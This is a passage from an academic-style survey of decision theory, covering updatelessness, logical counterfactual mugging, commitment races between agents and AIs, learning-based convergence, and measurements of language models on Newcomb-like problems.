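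How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on how many such situations an agent starts out in. For a person there may be almost none, since nobody has modelled us closely enough to tell whether we would make an exception for early predictions. Anyone who takes cooperation with distant agents seriously will think the disagreement matters much more, because those agents may control most resources and no rewrite can affect them. AI systems could also start out in such situations with nearby agents, if many copies of a model exist before any of them can change how it chooses.

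### Treating the dispute as one about commitment

A 2026 proposal would treat much of this debate as being about commitment. Decision theory would still cover which act is rational now, while a separate subject, commitment theory, would cover what an agent should bind itself to do later. For example, nearly everyone agrees that if a blackmailer makes threats only when he foresees payment, you should bind yourself in advance to refuse him, if you can. The proposal extends this to a single general commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who makes this commitment will pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, without having to believe that paying is rational once they are safe in town.

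The proposal is most appealing in cases where FDT looks absurd. In a variant of one of MacAskill's examples, an agent can see a live bomb in the left-hand box. Choosing the right-hand box will cover the agent's living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would choose the right-hand box. FDT can recommend taking the left-hand box and burning to death. To many philosophers, calling this choice rational seems to refute FDT. The choice is easier to understand as a commitment, because beforehand the agent accepted a tiny risk of death to avoid hours of cleaning, and it then had extraordinarily bad luck.

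On this approach, people who disagree about what rationality requires could still act alike, which is convergence in the looser sense. But they need counterfactuals to work out what "would have been good" to commit to. A strict CDT agent will say that no commitment made at 7am could have helped, because the scan happened at 6am. The proposal also leaves open what to commit to when the other party is similar to the agent but not identical. The cut-and-forget agent and the forget-only agent could both make the general commitment in good faith and then disagree about whether it requires them to cooperate with the stranger.

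## How much of what it has computed should an agent ignore when it chooses a policy?

If an agent commits to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to, it still needs to know whose beliefs to use when judging what "would have been good". An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) uses the beliefs it had before its observations. Which beliefs those are is clear enough for a coin toss, which the agent sees at a definite moment, but less clear for facts it works out by thinking. An agent's logical prior is the set of probabilities it gives to logical facts before it has computed them. Logical updatelessness means choosing a policy using such a prior and ignoring some of the facts the agent has since computed.

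### A mugging on a digit of pi

Logical counterfactual mugging replaces the predictor's coin with a distant digit of pi, say the trillionth. If the digit is even, she asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, she gives the agent $1,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gives to "odd" when it chooses its policy. A policy of paying is then worth

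$1,000 × *p* − $100 × (1 − *p*) = $1,100 × *p* − $100.

With even odds, this comes to $450. It is positive only if *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%.

| Belief when choosing the policy | Value of a policy of paying | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% likely to be odd | $450 | Pays if asked |
| 5% likely to be odd | −$45 | Refuses if asked |
| Has computed that it is even | −$100 | Refuses when asked |
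| Has computed that it is odd | $1,000 | Would pay, but she never asks |

As with the coin, the first two agents keep their opposite policies after both learn that the digit is even. An agent that computes the digit first and uses the result never pays.

Agents would rarely have such different priors about a digit of pi. An agent that has not calculated the digit has little reason to assign a probability far from 50%, which is well above the threshold of 1/11. Agents are more likely to disagree about something like an unproved conjecture, where no set of similar cases suggests a starting probability. Even agents with the same logical prior can disagree if they have computed different facts and use those facts.

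### What the predictor supposes about pi

The predictor's offer also depends on a logical counterfactual. If the digit is odd, she has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even, and she could use either of the two methods that Soto discussed.

If she tells the unaltered program that the digit is even when it is odd, an agent that can compute the digit will notice that the report is false. It can then agree to pay without losing any real money. If the digit is even, the agent will compute that and refuse. It collects $1,000 when the digit is odd and loses nothing when it is even, so it has no reason to ignore the digit.

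If she instead alters the part of the program that computes the digit, an agent that pays only when it computes an odd digit will refuse and miss the $1,000.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* describes how the result can depend on the way an agent is built. Two agents both know that the digit is odd, but one uses logical inductor A and the other uses logical inductor B. Most of the wealth in A belongs to traders that compute pi in obscure ways, which the predictor's alterations miss, while most of the wealth in B belongs to traders that her alterations reach. When she supposes that the digit is even, A still gives "odd" a high probability, so its agent thinks that paying is nearly free and agrees to pay. B gives "even" a high probability, so its agent refuses. The first agent gets the reward and the second gets nothing, although both had the same belief about the digit.

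She could not easily solve this by altering more traders, because some compute pi by random sampling, some by encrypted methods, and some by methods nobody has invented yet. To deceive them all, she would have to falsify more and more of mathematics. The essay concludes that "counterlogicals don't exist" and that the problem is unfair because it rewards an agent for how it thinks.

The essay advises an agent to learn everything that the predictor will hold fixed and then choose a policy about the rest. Suppose the predictor will pay $2 if a bit is 1 and ask for $1 if it is 0. A second bit, the hint, matches the first 75% of the time. An agent that ignores the hint and always pays expects $0.50. If it looks at the hint, it can plan to pay only when the hint is 1. The hint is 1 half the time, and the plan is then worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. Otherwise the plan is worth nothing, so the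 agent expects about $0.63. Looking is better as long as the predictor keeps the hint the same when she imagines the first bit changing. If she would change the hint too, the agent should choose its policy before it looks.

This advice gives a definite answer for an agent that knows its predictor. The agent only has to work out what the predictor's program will do, and doesn't have to care about worlds where arithmetic is different. But agents that expect different predictors will ignore different facts, and the advice does not cover how a predictor should make her suppositions.

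### Why an agent might keep its logical prior

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), Slepnev argues for ignoring computed facts. Suppose an AI has to write a program P that will face the mugging on the millionth digit of pi, and the AI will receive P's winnings. The AI can't calculate the digit, but P can. The AI only has to decide whether P should pay if asked, which is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that considers odd and even equally likely will accept, so P will pay even when it is as obvious to P that the digit is even as that 2 + 2 = 4.

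An AI that later gains computing power is in the same position as P. If it should act as its weaker self would have wanted, it seems to need a logical prior that never changes. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a less drastic approach. The agent would inherit its logical prior from creators who could not calculate the digit. It would refuse to use the digit in the mugging, but would still calculate it if someone offered an ordinary bet on it. The workshop produced an algorithm called UDT 1.5, and *Naturalistic Logical Updates* later proposed a different prior for the same purpose.

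Garrabrant found a similar conflict inside a single agent and called it the second major obstacle for decision theories based on logical inductors. The agent chooses between taking 5 and taking 10. It knows a bit *b*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a much more powerful predictor does not know *b*. The agent gets a large bonus only if *b* is 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would take 5 if *b* were 0.

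Suppose the bonus is 100. A policy of taking 10 when *b* is 1 and 5 when *b* is 0 earns 110 half the time and 5 otherwise, or 57.5 on average. An agent that uses its knowledge of *b* takes 10 in both cases and earns 10. When *b* is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if *b* were 0, and when *b* is 0, the prediction does not affect its payoff. The earlier problem with exploration does not arise here, because this predictor can foresee when the agent will explore.

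Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. People who have no secret sometimes accept social awkwardness to behave as they would if they had one, because if they were open now, a change in their behaviour later would give them away. Poker depends on the same kind of consistency. The problem also threatens reflective stability, because an agent that has not yet learned *b* would want to commit to taking 5 if *b* turns out to be 0.

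If *b* were an ordinary observation, a UDT agent would go back to its prior and choose the better policy. Garrabrant did not know how to do this with a logical inductor. The inductor's old prices are on record, but they are not a Bayesian prior that yields all its later beliefs through updating.

### A weak agent that chooses a strong one

Before describing this obstacle, Garrabrant had argued that logical updatelessness amounts to choosing a successor theory. The argument runs as follows:

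1. An agent cannot ignore all computation when it chooses a policy, because choosing a policy is itself a computation.
2. It can instead choose its policy within a fixed computing budget. It uses any fact it can compute within the budget and treats harder facts as observations still to come.
3. Its policy then lists an act for each way the harder computations might turn out.
4. Such a list is equivalent to a single program that does the harder computations and then acts on the results.
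5. The agent is therefore choosing a program to run once it has more computing power, which is what it does when it chooses a successor.

On this view, an agent becomes logically updateless just by gaining computing power while it is able to rewrite itself. But this does not determine which policy it ends up with. The weak agent still needs a computing budget and a decision theory to choose its policy, and causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) lead to different successors.

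Wei Dai, who had proposed something similar in 2011, pointed out that if the budget is too small, the agent's logical probabilities may be so poor that it chooses a terrible policy. But if the budget is too large, the agent may learn facts that weaken its position when it bargains with others who are predicting it. When several developers build AIs, each has a reason to give its own AI less time to think than would otherwise be best, so that it commits before the others do.

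Garrabrant responded by leaving the budget as an adjustable setting, the stage of a logical inductor that the agent uses. Garrabrant aimed to prove that an agent with a high enough setting does well on sufficiently distant problems, but accepted that this would not settle which setting to use. Paul Christiano questioned whether designers need to settle such matters, arguing that if they trust an agent's decisions, they should also trust its choice of successor. That may reassure the designers of a single AI, but it gives no reason to think that AIs with different budgets would choose alike.

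### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the contest that Dai's dilemma can lead to. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other then does best to swerve. A driver is "first" in this sense if she commits before she learns what the other has committed to, regardless of who committed earlier by the clock.

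An agent can learn about its opponent just by thinking. As Levine notes, a logical inductor can give an agent some confidence about what an unfamiliar program will do before any proof is available. In a game of Chicken, an agent that concludes its opponent will not swerve has a reason to swerve, and an opponent who foresees this has a reason not to. Each may therefore want to commit before thinking much about the other. If both commit early to going straight, they crash.

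In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each reflect on bargaining and decide early on to resist and severely punish bullies. Their policies are almost the same, but they define bullying using different standard rules for dividing the gains from cooperation. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their policies commit them to war.

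Yudkowsky thought only agents that were in some sense foolish would get into such races. Suppose two players must agree on how to divide $10, and one insists on $6. Yudkowsky would have the other player accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The player demanding $6 would then get a little less than $5 on average, and so would gain nothing by committing to the demand early. Dai did not know how to generalise this into a decision theory, and Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't resolve. To apply the rule, a player must also have a view of what is fair. If the player demanding $6 sincerely thinks that is fair, the two will end up with nothing about one time in six.

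*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that agents avoid looking at each other's commitments until they have made their own, and then use penalties that keep the losses from small conflicts small. Suppose two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each will destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each penalty increases the other, but they converge, leaving each agent with 47%.

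The post's author soon found a possible flaw. An agent might plan to give in to opponents who had made themselves immovable without expecting it to give in. This exception would seem harmless to the agent, since it covers only opponents who did not expect it to give in and so does not encourage those who foresee it. But if agents add the exception, making oneself immovable without looking becomes a winning strategy again, and the race may return.

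### Will superintelligences ignore the same facts?

In 2024, Soto argued against the common assumption that superintelligences (AIs far more capable than people) will all be updateless and therefore cooperate easily. "Updateless" covers a wide range of agents, because an agent can ignore some facts and use others. Each fact it uses helps it in some situations and leaves it open to exploitation in others. It can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, the agent has already lost the strategic benefit of ignoring them, and if it doesn't, the agent is updateless about them.

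Soto had worked with Demski on a framework that used logical inductors to let the agent learn logical facts over time. The framework did not remove the trade-off, and it left a free parameter that determines what the agent updates on. An agent has to set this parameter using its early beliefs, which depend on its prior and on the order in which it happened to think of things. Becoming smarter may not help much, because a superintelligence has to predict the reactions of other superintelligences that also know more game theory than we do.

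Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would converge on the same neatly specified level of updatelessness. This estimate also covered whether that level would be high and whether superintelligences would coordinate easily from the start. It is a personal judgement, and Soto acknowledged that superintelligences might recognise which kinds of fact are usually safe to learn and so have no trouble coordinating.

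Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribed updatelessness. An updateless agent doesn't need to stay ignorant, because it responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. Learning can harm it only if someone sets out to punish it for having learned, accepting some loss to do so. Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said that describing agents as "scared" of information was a caricature. They still disagree about when an agent should let its acts depend on what it learns. Soto thinks no rule settles this independently of the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors will answer differently and may fail to coordinate.

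Yudkowsky's reply shows why an updateless agent can safely calculate the trillionth digit of pi, but it does not determine which past self the agent should obey. An agent that gains computing power gradually has had many past selves, and only some of them had already computed the digit.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Several researchers have looked for a way to let an agent correct a bad prior without giving up the benefits of commitment. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that think of a possibility they had missed entirely. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan, while an open-minded agent asks what prior it should have given the new possibility at the start and follows the policy it should have chosen with that prior.

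In their example, Alice plays Chicken against an opponent who moves first after perfectly predicting what she will do. If she plans to keep going whatever happens, he will swerve, so she makes that plan. To her surprise, he keeps going, and she realises that he might be a "crazy" opponent who never swerves. A crash costs her 10 and swerving costs her 1, so by her revised prior she should swerve if the probability of a crazy opponent is more than 1/10.

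But a normal opponent can foresee this change of mind, so he will keep going to make her think of crazy opponents, and she will swerve. Macé and colleagues also define a version that refuses to reconsider whenever doing so would make it exploitable, but it keeps going and crashes if its opponent really is crazy. They prefer the exploitable version, and show that in general no agent can have both advantages.

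They leave open how an agent should set its revised prior. An agent that treats the two kinds of opponent as equally likely would swerve, while one that studied how such opponents arise and settled on 5% would keep going. They also set aside how to apply the idea to logical facts.

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2024) takes the idea further with an example in which a predictor asks for another $100 every week based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid $10,000 a week. A UDT agent keeps paying forever. Demski expects this to make many people uneasy after a hundred weeks, and more so if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

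Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to being born in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update on everything. If the agent chooses its policy using that prior, it will refuse counterfactual muggings even when it is born on Earth, where the lizards don't exist. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior will contain many such possibilities.

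Demski considers a remedy called Eventual Learning. The agent applies UDT with a prior updated on everything it observed up to some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward without limit. The agent therefore eventually accepts every fact, but the definition does not specify how quickly. In the weekly mugging, an agent with a ten-week delay would pay about $1,000 before it stopped, and one with a hundred-week delay would pay about $10,000. Demski offers the condition mainly to show what UDT lacks and does not endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

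In a discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT*, Soto objected that nobody can distinguish safe updates from unsafe ones in general, and that someone could punish an agent even for updating its view of which prior to endorse. Demski answered that an agent could accept some of the predictor's offers and refuse others, and so get part of the benefit of each approach. Another participant proposed using a fixed prior for physical facts but learning freely about logical ones. If every agent did this, none would pay in the mugging on pi once it had computed the digit. But a weak agent that expected the mugging would still have a reason to write a successor that paid.

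Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) offers a more concrete proposal. An AI gives even odds to two hypotheses about what people value, puppies or rainbows. It can find out which is true within seconds of being switched on. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose that people also care, just as much, about what the AI would have made if the other hypothesis had been true. The AI can then compare two policies:

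- Always making rainbows is worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, or 100 on average.
- Making whatever people turn out to value is worth 100 in one case and 90 in the other, or 95 on average.

A UDT agent makes rainbows even after it learns that people want puppies. Geometric UDT instead chooses a policy by bargaining between the two hypotheses. If bargaining fails, each hypothesis gets what it would get from an AI that simply updated. The agent looks for policies that are better than this for both hypotheses and chooses the one with the largest product of gains. In this example, any policy that is better for one hypothesis is worse for the other, so the AI makes what people want.

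One reader objected that if people care equally about both worlds, always making rainbows is correct because they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that the negotiated policy is better by people's true values, whichever those are, than one that might ignore them completely. If two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite order, any change that is better under one is worse under the other, and the method can't recognise improvements under the remaining hypotheses. Its results can also depend on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses and on the bargaining rule, so two agents could both follow Geometric UDT and still adopt different policies. Demski chose the Nash solution mostly out of habit and would consider others.

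A later critic of UDT thinks its supporters take consistency too far, since one early mistake about mathematics could leave an updateless agent following a foolish strategy forever. The critic suggests that an agent could instead follow EDT and choose its policies using everything it currently knows. It would then do well in problems like Newcomb's if it anticipated them. However, if it could rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, it might still commit to policies when it knew almost nothing. The critic expects such an agent to change itself repeatedly, in increasingly obscure ways that simple decision theories may be unable to describe. The policies of two such agents would then depend on what each knew at the time of its changes.

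## Could success, competition or hedging bring agents together anyway?

Agents might come to make similar choices without agreeing on what a logical counterfactual is. They could all copy whichever procedure earns the most, or agents with worse procedures could lose out until only one kind was left. Agents could also learn similar habits from similar rewards, and those that can't decide between theories could hedge.

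### Adopting whatever earns most

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) argues that we should use whichever decision theory best maximises expected utility, since that is the goal of every such theory, rather than debate which one makes the most metaphysical sense.

To find the winner, we have to compare what agents actually earn, not the expected utilities they calculate. As Topper also explains, those utilities depend on each theory's own counterfactuals. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent calculates that two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, while an EDT agent calculates that it earns $979,000 less. To compare actual earnings, Topper made the theories compete in a simulated evolutionary environment.

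Even then, we need a way to compare the earnings. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists often call one theory better than another without giving a measure of performance. Sjölander's measure is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made everyone in a population follow a given theory, for example through education. CDT does at least as well as EDT on this measure if people's beliefs are accurate and their theory affects their utility only through their acts.

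Newcomb's problem breaks the condition about acts, because the predictor may be able to detect people's decision theory from their eye movements, body language or brain activity. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that she predicts two-boxing if the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. With the usual payoffs, CDT followers then earn more than EDT followers by

$1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ.

CDT therefore wins only if Δ is below 0.1%. If the policy takes effect after the predictor has studied everyone, Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000. If it takes effect before then, Δ is close to 1 and EDT wins easily.

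We could also skip the intervention and look up how existing one-boxers and two-boxers have fared. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the three comparisons come out as follows:

| Way of comparing procedures | One-boxers earn | Two-boxers earn |
|---|---|---|
| Look up agents who already use each one | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Assign procedures before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
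| Assign procedures after the prediction | $1,000 less than two-boxers | $1,000 more than one-boxers |

An agent facing a prediction that has already been made has to decide which comparison is relevant. An EDT agent will look at the existing records, while a CDT agent will want to assign procedures after the prediction. An FDT agent wants to know what the predictor's model would have returned if the algorithm it shares with the agent had returned something else. Neither of the first two methods measures that, so the FDT agent's comparison still depends on the disputed counterfactual.

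The same thing happens between two versions of FDT when an agent faces the stranger whose choice matches its own 90% of the time because the same argument influenced both. A forget-only agent can cite the records, in which cooperators average 1.8 and defectors 1.2. But if an experimenter assigned the agent's choice at random after the stranger had decided, defectors would earn 1 more than cooperators, and a cut-and-forget agent can cite that result.

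### When payoffs can settle it

Payoffs settle which decision procedure is best to install when someone can install procedures before anyone examines them, run them many times and compare what they earn. Suppose an engineer writes 1,000 programs, half of which one-box, and a predictor reads each program's code before filling its boxes. Because the code is written before the predictor reads it, the engineer can observe how it affects what each program earns. Engineers who follow CDT, EDT or FDT would all conclude that they should install one-boxers.

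But it can be hard to say what counts as repeating a problem. Suppose one agent always pays in the logical mugging and another always refuses, and each faces it 1,000 times, with a different distant digit of pi each time. About half the digits will be odd, so the payer earns about $450 per round and the refuser earns nothing. If they instead face the trillionth digit 1,000 times, and it is even, the payer loses $100,000. Before we can use either record to compare the agents, we have to decide whether to treat the trillionth digit as one of many that might have come up or as a fixed fact. Updateless agents with different logical priors already disagree about something close to this.

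Earnings also depend on who else is playing, so the most successful procedure in one population may not be the most successful in another. Wei Dai pointed out that a few CDT agents hidden among UDT agents can do better than the rest, although a population made up entirely of CDT agents would do worse.

### Taking $9.99 out of $10

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Yudkowsky used this game in a 2018 online exchange with the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen. Cohen was more than 99% sure that a superintelligence with the right goals would bring about a good future even if it followed CDT.

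Yudkowsky's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that follows a logical decision theory predictably refuses any offer below $9.99.
2. A CDT agent treats this policy as something it cannot affect. It prefers one cent to nothing, so it offers $9.99.
3. The logical agent can foresee this response, so it gains by having the policy.
4. The CDT agent considers building a successor that would offer less. It expects the logical agent to refuse the successor's offers too, so it sees no benefit.

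If this argument is right, CDT agents can't escape the problem by rewriting themselves. Yudkowsky still thought CDT might be good enough for an AI with a limited task, as long as the AI could not freely modify itself and thought only about a narrow range of things.

Cohen asked why a CDT agent could not make itself unexploitable before any dangerous rival existed. Yudkowsky replied that the rival would simulate the reasoning the agent used to choose its successor, and that a CDT agent does not think it controls the results of that simulation.

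Cohen then questioned what counts as a successor of a CDT agent. Some humans have already followed CDT, so almost any future AI could count as a successor. If the logical agent exploits all such AIs, their designers can't prevent the exploitation by choosing another theory. If it treats some kind of agent fairly, a CDT agent has a reason to build that kind. Yudkowsky answered that the successor of CDT is a particular algorithm, which CDT agents would all tend to build. Linda Linsefors, another participant, pointed out that the logical agent would also need to know the successor's history, which the successor might be able to hide.

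Cohen's case is strong if the rival does not exist yet and will study the successor directly. The successor's code then physically affects what the rival expects, so a CDT agent has good reason to make the successor a tough bargainer. Yudkowsky's case is strong if the rival bases its policy on the CDT agent's original reasoning. Refusing anything below $9.99 is also a gamble for the rival. If its opponents would otherwise have offered $5, it earns more by refusing only if at least slightly more than half of them give in.

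Cohen also replied that the first superintelligence could gain enough power to stop anyone from building a rival. There might then be only one decision theory left, but it would be whichever one that superintelligence happened to have.

Even if Yudkowsky is right that CDT agents lose most of their resources to logical agents, the winners could still disagree. Two logical agents cannot both take $9.99 of the same $10, so they face commitment races. This kind of competition also would not favor either the cut-and-forget or the forget-only version of FDT. Both versions treat a rival's simulation of the agent as depending on the agent's output, so both give the agent the same reason to refuse bad offers.

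These two versions differ about strangers whose only connection to the agent is a shared influence. If the strangers live too far away to trade or fight with the agent, their choices can't affect whether it survives. An agent that gives up resources to cooperate with them gets nothing back locally, so local competition would favour agents that don't cooperate, even if cooperating were the correct choice.

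### What reward teaches

A value-based learner can avoid counterfactuals by usually taking the act with the highest estimated reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied how such learners fare when their rewards depend on their policy as well as their acts. In one of their examples, other drivers learn that a careful self-driving car will give way, so they cut in front of it more often. An experiment that made the car drive carefully on random days would not detect this effect, because other drivers would not know which days those were.

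In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent will one-box. One-boxing earns 10*p* on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10*p*. Two-boxing is better by 5 whatever *p* is, so a learner that settles on a policy must settle on two-boxing. It then earns 5, although it would earn 10 if it always one-boxed. The theorem behind this result applies to learners that keep exploring, form accurate estimates of each act's payoff if their policy settles, and eventually take the act with the highest estimate almost always.

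Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards vary continuously with the policy. But a learner may never reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, the agent earns 10 if it avoids Death and nothing if it doesn't, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. Suppose the agent currently goes to Damascus 99% of the time:

1. Going to Damascus earns 0.1 on average, and going to Aleppo earns 9.9.
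2. The agent's occasional trips to Aleppo do well, so its estimate for Aleppo overtakes its estimate for Damascus.
3. It starts going to Aleppo almost every time, and so does Death.
4. Now Damascus earns 9.9 and Aleppo earns 0.1, so the agent eventually switches back.

The only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. A learner that always strongly favours the act with the highest estimated value cannot do this, so its policy never converges.

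Learners can also converge to different policies. Suppose an agent and an opponent with the same policy each choose *a* or *b*. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable. Early luck could lead two learners with the same program to settle on different policies, and one would earn twice as much as the other. If the unlucky learner occasionally tries *a*, its opponent nearly always chooses *b*, so it has no reason to change.

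The designer's choice of what the learner evaluates also matters. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results in which learners that estimate the value of whole policies, instead of acts, usually converge to the policy that is best by EDT's standards. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is one-boxing. Two designers could therefore build learners that face the same predictor but take different numbers of boxes.

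### Learning counterfactuals from experience

Kocurek suggested that artificial agents could use machine learning to find the similarity rankings or graphs that yield the most utility across typical situations. This would make agents more alike if their designers agreed on the situations and on how to score performance, since both choices affect the result. In the training that moved Kimi K2.6 towards CDT, for example, the scoring favoured defection.

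Agents with different counterfactuals could also pass the same training. Suppose the training consists of Newcomb's problem with an accurate simulator and prisoner's dilemmas against exact copies. The cut-and-forget and forget-only versions would earn the same rewards, but the two would still act differently toward a stranger who shares an influence with them.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an idealised agent that learns to predict its own acts along with everything else. Its hypotheses describe whole universes, itself included, and it gives simpler universes a higher prior probability. A universe containing two similar agents takes less information to describe than one containing two unrelated agents, so the agent starts out somewhat expecting others to be like it. It treats its own choice to cooperate as evidence about what similar agents will do, and it cooperates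 with its twin.

The paper proves that such agents come close to what it calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts correlate with those of others. The proof requires each agent's prior to give some probability to the true universe, and the definition of a best response requires the agent to give every act a probability above zero. The agents learn to predict correctly only the events they actually experience, so they could still have different beliefs about acts they never take.

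The researchers chose the agents' evidential reasoning; it did not come out of this learning process. They considered having agents plan with the learned model by conditioning on their own acts, as in EDT, or by revising their beliefs only in response to what they observe, as in CDT. They preferred the evidential method because it allows new ways to cooperate and fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. They left out FDT because they found it hard to formalise in this setting. Two agents with the same prior and the same history could therefore follow different decision theories.

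### Do stronger language models agree more?

The best-known measurements use DTBench, a set of questions written mostly by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, an AI research group, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to one-box. In 2024, Oesterheld and others found that models with a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to one-box. In *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, from early 2026, all the models took one box in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the smoking lesion problem. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, it again found that more capable models favoured EDT more. In a later comparison, the correlation between ability on DTBench and preferring EDT to CDT was 0.8 across all developers' models, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Stronger models seem to agree more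 in rejecting CDT, but most DTBench questions do not distinguish EDT from FDT.

This agreement is different from convergence through reflection. The models learned from much of the same text, and some developers may have trained their models on the output of others. In one test, Claude Fable two-boxed when asked in the ordinary way and one-boxed when told to ignore what most philosophers think. Some of the questions are also poor measures of attitude. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes a question in which an assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. A model that says the assistant need not warn the programmer is counted as favouring CDT, although it may not favour CDT at all. A better test would be to train models to favour different theories, let them reflect for a long time and see whether they come to agree.

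Models also respond differently to being told how similar another player is. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) put nine models in a prisoner's dilemma and gave each a score from 0% to 100% for its similarity to the other player. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, but the score at which they became fully cooperative varied between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%, and GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every score.

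The models' written reasoning suggests one source of disagreement. Several treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they then had to guess what it would do otherwise. Most often they assumed it would defect. In a few cases they assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a score of 60%, the choice depends on this guess:

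| If the other player does not match | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| It defects | 1.2 | 1 |
| It does the opposite | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Two models could therefore accept the same score, both reason evidentially and still act differently. A score measures how often two players make the same choice, but not how one player's choice depends on the other's.

### Acting where the definitions agree

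An agent that can't choose between definitions of logical counterfactuals could do whatever all the acceptable ones recommend. This works well in easy cases such as Newcomb's problem and exact twins, where Hebbar's four versions of the logical do-operator agree, given the usual graphs.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, two of the four versions recommend paying and two recommend not paying. If one agent accepts only the first two and another accepts only the last two, both could follow the rule of acting where acceptable definitions agree, yet one would pay and the other would not.

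The agent also needs a rule for cases where the acceptable definitions disagree. Suppose it accepts both the cut-and-forget and forget-only versions, and thinks it 90% likely that the stranger will cooperate:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Forget only | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Cut and forget | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Two reasonable forms of caution lead to different choices here. If the agent picks the act with the better worst case, it cooperates, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. If it tries to limit how much it could lose by trusting the wrong definition, it defects, because defecting risks losing only 0.6 while cooperating risks losing 1.

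### Weighing theories by their stakes

In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent who is unsure between CDT and EDT should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. In their main example, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and is otherwise empty.

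Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. According to CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life. According to EDT, taking only box B saves 8.8 more lives on average. An agent could multiply each theory's difference by her confidence in it. If she is 90% confident in CDT and 10% confident in EDT, the results are 0.9 for two-boxing and 0.88 for one-boxing, so she takes both boxes.

But the universe is probably very large, and many agents like her may face similar choices. If even one other agent's choice is perfectly correlated with hers, her one-boxing is evidence that twice as many people will live. The total for one-boxing doubles to 1.76, while the total for two-boxing stays at 0.9 because she has no physical effect on the other agent. If there were twelve perfectly correlated agents, including her, she would one-box even if she were 99% confident in CDT.

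To compare the theories in this way, she has to measure their stakes on the same scale. MacAskill and colleagues argue that she can, because CDT and EDT differ in which probabilities they use, not in how they value a life. Correlated agents can also lower the stakes for EDT. In one of their examples, an evil twin faces the same choice with half as much money and gives whatever he wins to a cause that undoes the agent's good work. This lowers the stakes for EDT from $9,600 to $4,800 and leaves the stakes for CDT at $10,000.

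They support hedging with simpler cases too. If box A is certainly empty, a CDT agent doesn't care whether she takes it, but an EDT agent strongly prefers to leave it. Someone who is 90% confident in CDT still seems to have good reason to take only box B. In another case, an agent facing a decision with several lives at stake can pay $5 for a book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct. Not buying it would seem reckless, yet CDT and EDT each imply that she should save the $5 and act immediately.

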